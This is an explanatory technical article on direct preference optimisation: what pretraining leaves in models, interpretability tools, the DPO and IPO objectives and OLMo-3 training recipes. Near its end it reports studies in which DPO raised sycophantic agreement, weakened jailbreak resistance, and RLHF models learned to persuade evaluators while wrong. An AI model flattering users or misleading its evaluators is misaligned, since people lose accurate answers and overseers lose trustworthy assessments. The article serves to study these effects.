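# Direct preference optimisation as an anchor for pretrained language models: outputs, internal concepts and failures

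## What pretraining leaves in a model and what anchoring could mean

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Developers use it to make models more helpful, more civil and sometimes more accurate. The model has already learned from an enormous body of text, much of it unhelpful and some of it false or abusive. How firmly DPO can anchor the model to true or civil answers depends on what pretraining left in it and on what "anchor" means.

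### Learning to continue every kind of text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. During pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a web page, book or forum thread. The result is called the base model. The training objective has no term for truth or politeness. When a post opens with abuse, the best prediction is often more abuse, and a model that softened the continuation would have a higher loss.

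Toxic pages are a small share of the training text, but filtering does not get rid of them. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) prompted GPT-4o to label a million pages from each of three collections. GPT-4o classed 4.1% of pages as toxic in Common Crawl, the raw web scrape, compared with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, which are both filtered. Six base models also continued about 10,000 openings taken from web pages. Toxic openings led to toxic text 76% of the time, compared with about 10% for safe openings. The 76% is probably too high, because the labeller judged each opening together with its continuation, so the opening's own toxicity counted.

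A language model needs some model of who is writing to predict text by many different writers well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a base model to an author with many characters in mind. In their example, Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues the story by having David write a lukewarm one. Such a character is usually called a persona, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A base model can continue many personas, depending on the opening, so it has no single settled voice.

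Truth works in a similar way. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model would track it at all: false statements tend to occur near other false statements. Take pairs of statements that are both correct with probability ρ and otherwise filled in at random. A model that works out from the first statement which case applies saves

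H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second, provided there are many possible answers. That is a full bit at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. Their evidence for clustering in real text is thin. It comes from news articles in which annotators marked events as certainly not having happened, and an article can report a non-event quite truthfully. The behaviour of a real model fits better. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, two false sentences placed before a factual one made the correct ending 4.55 times less probable than two true sentences did. The model had the right answer available and gave it less weight in false company.

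*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) suggests that next-token training only weakly favours the correct answer when the corpus contradicts itself. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the total probability it assigned to the correct solution and all possible wrong ones. When the errors were random, the correct solution's share reached 59% at 86 million parameters, and smaller models showed no preference. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share stayed slightly below 50% at every size, although the correct solution did gain share against errors from a different single rule. Arithmetic in small models is very different from medical myths on the web, but a misconception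 that everyone states in the same way seems to be the sort of error that next-token training would leave uncorrected. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark built around such misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for the answers that result.

The balance also keeps shifting as pretraining goes on. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. They showed each checkpoint some obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about surprising ones, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Results swung between tracking what is true and what sounds true. On a companion test with a tempting wrong pattern in the answers, the 32-billion-parameter version's score fell from 81% to 0% and returned to 81.7% within about 40 billion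 tokens, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. The starting point for later training therefore depends partly on when pretraining happened to stop.

### From base model to assistant

Developers then train the base model further, usually in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example answers. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. Its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and trains the language model to score well on it, whereas DPO trains the language model on the comparisons directly. A further stage of reinforcement learning often rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as maths problems. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed OLMo-3-7B through its training, which included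 SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order.

Marks and colleagues argue that these stages mostly refine one persona, the Assistant, from the many that the model learned in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If they are right, the Assistant inherits its values from fragments of many speakers, and, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns, no developer may have intended some of those values.

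### Concepts as directions

To ask what DPO changes inside a model, one needs a picture of the inside. Each token has a vector, the residual stream, that every layer of the network reads from and adds to. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. A second component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds the output of its neurons. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, write the MLP's contribution as

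MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the residual stream, kᵢ is the key vector of neuron i, vᵢ is its value vector and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The key determines when the neuron fires, and the value is what it adds. GPT-2-medium, an old and small model that researchers still like to take apart, has 24 layers, 4,096 neurons in each, and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers.

If the stream had only two numbers and toxicity corresponded to the direction t = (0.6, 0.8), a token with x = (2, 1) would have a toxicity reading of x · t = 2. If σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, a neuron with the key (1, 0) and the value (0.3, 0.4) would have an activation of 2 for this token. The neuron would add 2 × (0.3, 0.4) = (0.6, 0.8), changing the stream to (2.6, 1.8) and raising the toxicity reading to 3. The model's concept space is the set of such directions, for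 toxicity, truth, politeness and so on, though the term has no standard definition in work on DPO.

Whether real concepts are represented as directions is an empirical question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the strong hypothesis that every feature is a direction from the weak one that some are. The strong version is false because some models represent certain features differently, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak version has many supporting cases, but each holds for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. The definition can make a large difference. In a model trained on the board game Othello, researchers looking for a direction that separates black stones from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but they reached 99% when they looked for one that separates "mine"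 from "yours".

### What the tools can show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether a concept can be read from them. In the example above, "toxic if x · t exceeds 1" is a probe. Lee, Bai and colleagues trained one on GPT-2-medium that separated toxic comments from civil ones with 94% accuracy. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what presence alone can prove in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. If the later layers of the toy model read only the direction u = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to t, the probe would still work perfectly, but the toxicity it measures would have no effect on the output.

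Steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, tests for such an effect. Subtracting 3t from (2.6, 1.8) gives (0.8, −0.6), which lowers the toxicity reading to zero but leaves the reading along u at 1. Steering would therefore show that the probe's direction has no effect on this model's output. In Llama-3-8B, Ravfogel and colleagues found a truth direction that did affect the output. They could classify statements as true or false with over 95% accuracy from the middle layers on, and adding the difference between the average "true" and "false" activations tended to make correct answers more probable, even after misleading sentences.

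Successful steering shows that pushing activations along a direction can change the output, but not that the model makes the same push in ordinary use. A large push may even produce activations that no real text would. Average effects can also mislead, because steering may do nothing on some questions and backfire on others, as earlier work found with questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of such questions in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The vectors were more reliable where examples with and without the behaviour separated cleanly along the steering direction, which suggests that a single direction approximated the concept poorly in the less reliable cases.

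In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one text, saves the activations at some layer, and copies them into a run on another text, or into another model with the same architecture. If copying one layer's activations from the base model into its DPO-trained version brings back the abusive answer, those activations are enough to restore it in that context. This result does not establish which concept the activations carry, or rule out other routes to the same answer.

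Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for. An SAE is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers adopted SAEs mainly because of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. The reconstruction is only approximate, however. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations with the reconstruction from one of the best SAEs of the time made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Barez and colleagues list other problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change with the random seed.

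The case for needing SAEs has weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition.

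### Outputs, representations and beliefs

When a model answers better after DPO, saying that it has "learned the truth" or "lost its toxicity" conflates three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that training changed the model's outputs. One can test this by asking new paraphrases of the training questions and comparing the probabilities of the answers before and after training. If the improvement disappears when the wording changes, the model learned little more than the specific strings it was trained on.

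Detecting a change in representations requires comparing the models' activations on identical text, because if each model writes its own answers, the activations will differ simply because the words do. One can also train a probe or extract a steering vector on the base model and test whether it still works on the tuned one, which it often does. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy from checkpoints as early as 0.22% of the way through OLMo-3's pretraining, and these still steered the finished assistant. However, steering by the same amount along the evil or sycophantic direction had less effect after DPO than before it. Reporting only one of these two results would be misleading.

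Belief is the hardest of the three, and the word is confusing unless we say what would count as evidence for it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) offer a usable standard in *Believe It or Not*. They planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F rather than 350 °F, and tested for three things. The model should apply the fact in tasks that never mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It should hold to the fact when challenged, including in a debate with a second model that argues against it. Truth probes should also classify the fact as they do ordinary knowledge.

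When instructions in the prompt supplied the false fact, the model used it in its work but often gave it up under pressure, so it passed the first of these tests and failed the others. Fine-tuning on thousands of generated documents that took the fact for granted worked much better, except where the fact contradicted basic knowledge. Even with fine-tuning, the tests could give conflicting results. A model trained to accept an inverse-cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It therefore seems better to describe the degree of belief on each test than to force a yes or no. The probe test also needs care, because a probe trained on obvious truths and falsehoods may measure whether a statement sounds true.

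### Three senses of "anchor"

The word "anchor" is also ambiguous. In the sense closest to the mathematics of DPO, it means staying near the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO that serves as the baseline for measuring changes in probability. A setting called β controls how strongly the method penalises departures from that copy. Staying near it preserves the model's fluency and general knowledge, but also its faults, such as repeating a popular myth.

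A developer who wants the model anchored to the facts usually means that it should be tied to preferred outputs and give accurate or civil answers on new topics, under provocation and after later training. This sense of anchoring conflicts with staying close to the reference model, since the model has to change wherever its old answer was wrong.

In the most ambitious sense, anchoring fixes the internal concepts themselves, so that the truth direction keeps its meaning and its influence on what the model writes. The DPO loss does not require this. For each pair, it contains four probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected answers under the trained model and the reference model, and no activations. Training changes activations only because the probabilities depend on them. In the two-number example, DPO could make toxic output less likely by shrinking the neuron's value vector, by turning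 its key, or by shifting the incoming stream so that the neuron does not activate. All three give the same loss if they produce the same output probabilities, even though the last leaves the toxic vector in place for some other input to trigger.

Something similar happens in unlearning, where developers train a model to lose hazardous knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models trained to forget material on cyberattacks and found that most of the tested methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

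## The DPO objective and the role of the reference model

DPO began as a way to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) motivate it with an example relevant to factual anchoring. A model should be able to recognise a misconception that half of all people believe, but it should not assert that misconception in half of its answers on the subject. They prove that, under one assumption about how raters choose, training directly on preference pairs has the same optimum as fitting a reward model and running reinforcement learning against it. The derivation also shows where the reference model enters the objective and how much it can restrain the trained model.

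### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the reference model, which is normally the model as it stood after SFT. Suppose that a reward r(x, y) measures how good each answer is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average E runs over answers drawn from π. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate, so β is the price of departure in units of reward. The penalty keeps the model near the text on which the reward is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

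This problem has an exact solution:

π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, include a short proof. Written in terms of π⋆, the objective becomes

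β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π⋆)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive, so the best choice is π = π⋆. If the reference model assigns one answer a thousandth of the probability of another, the less likely answer needs a reward advantage of β ln 1000, or about 6.9β, to become equally likely under π⋆.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible string. DPO avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward instead:

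r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The assumption about raters comes in here. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, raters prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ now stands for the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only the difference in reward matters. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can calculate. Replacing the unknown optimum π⋆ with the model in training, and maximising the probability of the labels that the raters actually gave, yields the DPO loss:

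L = −E[log σ(m)]

m = β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))

The two terms in m are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and m is the margin between them. Dropping Z(x) loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards whose difference depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal model.

The reference model supplies the DPO loss with only two log-probabilities per preference pair, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computed these once for all pairs, before the first update, and kept no second model in memory. The loss therefore doesn't include the reference model's probabilities for any other text that the trained model might produce.

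### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β E[σ(−m) (∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x))]

Each step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, with a weight of σ(−m), where m is the margin between their implicit rewards. At the start of training the model is identical to the reference model, so m is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.1 when m reaches 2.2 and rises to 0.9 when m is −2.2, so training concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the language model could degenerate.

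"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model. The margin measures movement away from the reference model, so the trained model can have a positive margin on a pair while still assigning the false answer a higher probability. Every pair starts with the same weight, whether the model ranked it correctly or backwards before DPO.

### Canberra and Sydney

Take the question of which city is the capital of Australia, and suppose that the reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30 and "Sydney" 0.60. The remaining 0.10 goes to other answers. The odds of true to false are therefore 0.5. Raters who see both answers prefer "Canberra" 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. Putting this gap into the formula for π⋆ gives

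optimal odds = 0.5 × 9^(1/β)

which is 4.5 at β = 1, 40.5 at β = 0.5 and about 1.7 billion at β = 0.1.

The gradient reaches zero at the same margin, ln 9. There, the 90% of labels that favour "Canberra" each have a weight of 0.1, and the 10% that favour "Sydney" each have a weight of 0.9. The "Sydney" labels therefore cancel out the "Canberra" labels, which stops training at this margin and keeps the odds finite.

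With a large enough β, the two main senses of "anchor" conflict. Above β ≈ 3.2, the optimal odds of "Canberra" over "Sydney" are below 1, so the model should still favour "Sydney" although nine raters in ten reject it. A small β has the opposite problem. At β = 0.1, "Canberra" overtakes "Sydney" when the margin is only 0.07, and the pair's weight has barely fallen, from 0.5 to 0.48. The loss does not mark the point at which the model becomes right, so training continues to raise the odds of "Canberra" almost as strongly as before.

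A small β changes long answers less than a one-word example suggests. At β = 0.1, a margin of ln 9 requires the log-odds to change by 22. Over answers of 500 tokens, that is 0.044 per token, which shifts relative probability by about 4.5% at each step. The same β can therefore change short factual answers completely while long answers still look much like the reference model's.

### When every label agrees

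Suppose all the raters prefer "Canberra". The Bradley-Terry model can only represent a probability of 1 with an infinite reward gap, which no finite penalty can offset, so the optimal probability of "Sydney" is zero whether β is 0.1 or 1,000. Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic, until the reference model no longer restrains the optimum.

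This can happen even when raters disagree in general, because each pair gets only a few ratings. If 90% of people prefer "Canberra" and the dataset contains three independent ratings, all three will favour it 73% of the time. With a single rating per pair, the data are always unanimous. According to Azar and colleagues, the older method suffers less because its separately trained reward model underfits such labels and returns a finite gap between the two answers' rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this unintended restraint.

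They also trained small models that chose among three answers without a prompt. When one answer was preferred in all its comparisons, DPO drove its probability to 1 at every penalty strength they tried. These experiments isolate the problem well but probably overstate it for language models. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so fitting one pair perfectly can worsen the fit on another, and developers stop training long before any probability reaches its limit.

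Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. It maximises the probability that the model's answer beats one drawn from a fixed comparison distribution, minus τ times the KL divergence, where τ does the job of β. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the gain from pushing further is always bounded. The loss for one pair becomes

(h − 1/(2τ))²

where h is the change in the log-odds of chosen to rejected since the reference model, or m/β in the notation above. Because the loss is a square, overshooting the target costs as much as falling short. The table gives the optimal odds of "Canberra" to "Sydney" for both methods, starting from 0.5.

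| β or τ | DPO, 90% agreement | DPO, unanimous | IPO, 90% agreement | IPO, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | no limit | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 40.5 | no limit | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 billion | no limit | 27 | 74 |

IPO does restore the reference model's influence, but this can preserve the reference model's errors. At τ = 1 the model still prefers "Sydney" even when every rater prefers the other answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows more generally that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair backwards if the reference model favoured the wrong answer by more than 1/(2τ) in log-odds. If a myth starts out a hundred times more likely than the truth, τ must be below about 0.11 to reverse the ranking. IPO also sets the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training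 signal on pairs where the two answers are nearly equally good and weakens it where one is much better. That seems the wrong way round for factual training, where plain errors should be corrected more strongly than matters of taste.

### Other ways to treat the reference term

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) labels each answer as good or bad on its own, so it doesn't need pairs. It uses the reference model twice. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how KTO takes β times the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model, then subtracts β times the average KL divergence between the two models. A good answer's gain in probability is therefore measured relative to how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model overall.

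SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, removes the reference model from the loss. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and asks the chosen one to win by a fixed margin γ:

−log σ((β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ)

Here |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. In the capital-city example, the factor of 0.5 disappears from the optimal odds, so the reference model's preference for "Sydney" matters only because training starts from that model. This makes a strong misconception easier to correct, but only the learning rate and the length of training then keep the new model close to the old one.

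Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) has no reference model either. It adds a preference term to ordinary supervised training on the chosen answers. This term compares the odds p/(1 − p) of the two answers, with p based on the average log-probability per token. The supervised term keeps the model close to the chosen text rather than to its own earlier behaviour. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF, a method from around the time of DPO that had already combined a comparison with supervised training. Its comparison term drops to zero once the chosen answer leads by a set amount.

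### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

Reinforcement learning and DPO have the same optimum in theory, but they average over different text. The KL penalty in the original objective applies to answers that the current model writes, while the DPO loss constrains only the answers in a dataset collected before training.

In the capital-city example at β = 1, the loss requires only that the odds of "Canberra" over "Sydney" be 4.5. The model could reach these odds with probabilities of 0.74 on "Canberra", 0.16 on "Sydney" and the original 0.10 on other answers. It could also reach them with 0.09, 0.02 and 0.89, which would make the chosen answer less likely than it was before training. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, although the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.45 in the first and 1.77 in the second. Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO, in which infinitely many models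 share the minimum because one possible answer never appears in a comparison. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism of both methods, which is that they control the ratio of the two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability moves.

Online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, would quickly expose the second model's problem. The current model writes new answers, a person or another model compares them, and training continues on the new pairs. If 89% of the probability had gone to other cities, most of the samples would name those cities, and the judge would mark them down. However, this method requires generating and judging answers throughout training, and the result depends on the quality of the judge. Developers can also work in rounds, collecting a new dataset from the latest model each time.

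In the original DPO recipe, Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the preference pairs came from the reference model. When they had to use an existing dataset and had no access to the model that had written it, they first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen answers, then used that as the reference. This compromise narrows the gap between the data and the model at the start of training, but it doesn't address the gap that opens later.

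The source of the samples can also change which model counts as best. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), the IPO objective scores each answer by how often it beats answers from the sampling distribution, so an answer's score can rise or fall when that distribution changes. DPO avoids this dependence in the ideal case where the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and every pair of answers appears in the data, but real datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

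### DPO in current training recipes

DPO was still a standard stage of open training recipes in 2025 and 2026, usually between SFT and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The best-documented case is OLMo-3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the three stages for Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Tülu 3, an earlier recipe from the same institute, uses the same order.

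The DPO dataset for the Instruct models, Dolci-Instruct-DPO, has 259,922 prompts, covering chat, maths, code, science, safety and other subjects. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs come from delta learning, in which Qwen3-32B writes the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, writes the rejected one. A GPT judge labelled another 125,000. Most of the rest are multi-turn conversations.

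In the delta-learning half, the larger model's answer is always labelled as preferred, without anyone checking which answer is better. This makes the labels unanimous in the sense that worried Azar and colleagues. The labels also don't track truth directly, so if the larger model repeats a myth that the smaller one avoids, training favours the myth. The developers' experience fits the theory to some extent. They trained for one pass over the data, tuned the size of the dataset, and reported that stopping early was important for good results.

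These pairs are useful because of the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers. On a development version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model, further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers paired with bad ones raised it to 72.9. When the developers built the judged pairs with a better judge and a stronger pool of models to write the answers, the results did not improve and sometimes got worse, apparently because the rejected answers had become too good. The developers fixed this by always including weak models in the pool and picking the worst answer as the rejected one.

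Settings for β vary more than one would expect from the theory. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses β = 0.1 in what it describes as the standard pipeline. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent Japanese model, reports β = 0.5, with the SFT model as the reference. The OLMo recipe uses β = 5, but it divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* explains. For a 500-token answer, this is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.01. Of the three recipes, OLMo's therefore has the weakest tie to the reference model for long answers and the strongest for answers of a few words.

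The last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, scores each answer instead of comparing answers. OLMo-3 uses this stage both for problems that a program can check and for open-ended chat, where another model gives the score. Running DPO first seems to help. The 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 71.9 with SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 with DPO in between, though each figure comes from one run. The OLMo-3 developers note that most recent open efforts to build reasoning models had left out preference training because they saw it as a way to match human taste rather than to add ability.

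The reinforcement learning stage in OLMo-3 has no KL penalty. The developers removed it to allow larger changes and saw no instability as a result. The final stage therefore has no explicit term to preserve whatever DPO achieved. Scores on PopQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects, give some idea of the consequences.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
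|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Instruct | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| OLMo-3 32B Think | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |

DPO raised the score by about four or five points in all four models, but the next stage reversed some or all of the gain, leaving two models below their SFT scores. These differences are much larger than the usual variation between runs, which the developers put at about 0.16 points. The higher scores after DPO don't necessarily reflect new knowledge, because the scoring appears to reward any answer that contains the correct string, and a model that writes more has more chances to include it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, DPO added two or three points in the Instruct models and made no difference in the Think models.

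Preference pairs can also teach traits that nobody intended. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain this with the formula for π⋆. If the reward is a sum of separate terms, such as helpfulness, safety and style, the optimal model multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor for each term. Any trait that happens to be more common in chosen answers also gets a factor. They found that models trained on Dolci preference data were less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) than the SFT model was.

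DPO can also make a model more likely to go along with what the user says, a side effect that bears more directly on factual anchoring. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate of this sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3-7B more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less of it than training on the delta-learning pairs alone.

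## Training on pairs that differ in factual accuracy

DPO teaches a model whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. To anchor a model to the facts, a developer therefore needs pairs that differ mainly in accuracy, and a way to decide which answer is more accurate. Checking answers by hand is slow. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that a professional takes about nine minutes to check one generated biography. They automated the labelling instead, and much of the later work on factual DPO follows the same steps.

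### Turning claims into preference pairs

Tian and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt from a language model. They used GPT-3.5 to split each answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello". They then scored the claims in one of two ways and averaged the scores for each answer.

One way to score an answer's factual accuracy uses FactScore, an existing metric. A small Llama model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, compares each claim in the answer with Wikipedia, and the answer's score is the fraction of claims that Wikipedia supports. The other way needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 rewrites each claim as a question ("What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"), Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one. If "cello" is the most common answer and appears 17 times, the score is 0.85.

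This confidence score relies on a model giving more varied answers when it doesn't know the right one. It fails when the model makes the same error every time, as it might with a popular myth. The method, as Tian and colleagues describe it, also doesn't compare the most common answer with the original claim. A claim that Ma is a flautist would lead to the same question and so would also score 0.85.

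The training data covered 296 well-known people, with ten biographies each, and 150 medical conditions, with six questions per condition and six answers per question. Ten answers to a prompt make 45 pairs, and six make 15. In each pair, the answer with the higher score is the chosen one, and ties are dropped. This gives at most 13,320 pairs for biographies and 13,500 for medical questions. The models went through SFT on all the sampled answers and then DPO on the pairs. The table shows the average number of correct and wrong facts per answer for Llama-2-7B, on people and conditions that were not in the training data. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's assistant version, trained on human preferences.

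| Llama-2-7B version | Biographies: correct / wrong | Share correct | Medical: correct / wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.03 / 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 / 5.50 | 63.6% |
| SFT only | 12.19 / 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 / 6.75 | 63.5% |
| DPO, Wikipedia score | 17.06 / 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 / 3.47 | 78.3% |
| DPO, confidence score | 11.31 / 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 / 4.80 | 70.4% |

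Training on the Wikipedia-scored pairs cut the error rate by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions compared with Llama-2-Chat. It also produced more correct facts than SFT, so the model did not become more accurate just by saying less. Training on the confidence-scored pairs worked less well. It removed most of the errors in biographies but also some correct facts, and on medical questions the Llama-1 version made slightly more errors than after SFT (6.88 against 6.31).

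Tian and colleagues used FactScore both to label the pairs and to grade the results, which could overstate the gain. They therefore paid people to check answers from the Llama-1 models against Wikipedia. Human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions, so most of the gain seems to be real. The style also changed, with GPT-4 rating the factual model as less conversational than the SFT model in 77.5% of 40 comparisons.

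### What ordinary preference labels reward

Most preference datasets record which answer a person or model preferred, and accuracy is only a small part of that choice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by models, and another group to mark the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating the most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

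In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, especially in assertive answers. They also thought that cautious answers contained more errors than normal ones, when they contained fewer. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived quality, but this doesn't show whether sounding confident made answers seem better or the reverse.

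Users choosing between answers in ordinary conversations can also prefer the less accurate one. In a sample of 50, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained an error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most errors. The sample is far too small to give a rate, but a preference dataset would record the worse answer as the preferred one in both cases.

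More accurate models don't always get more human approval, either. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared reinforcement learning on an imperfect imitation of human judgement with reinforcement learning on correctness alone. Models trained on the imitation learned to persuade evaluators even when their answers were wrong. Training on correctness raised accuracy, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell, partly because the reward didn't train the model to explain its correct answers convincingly.

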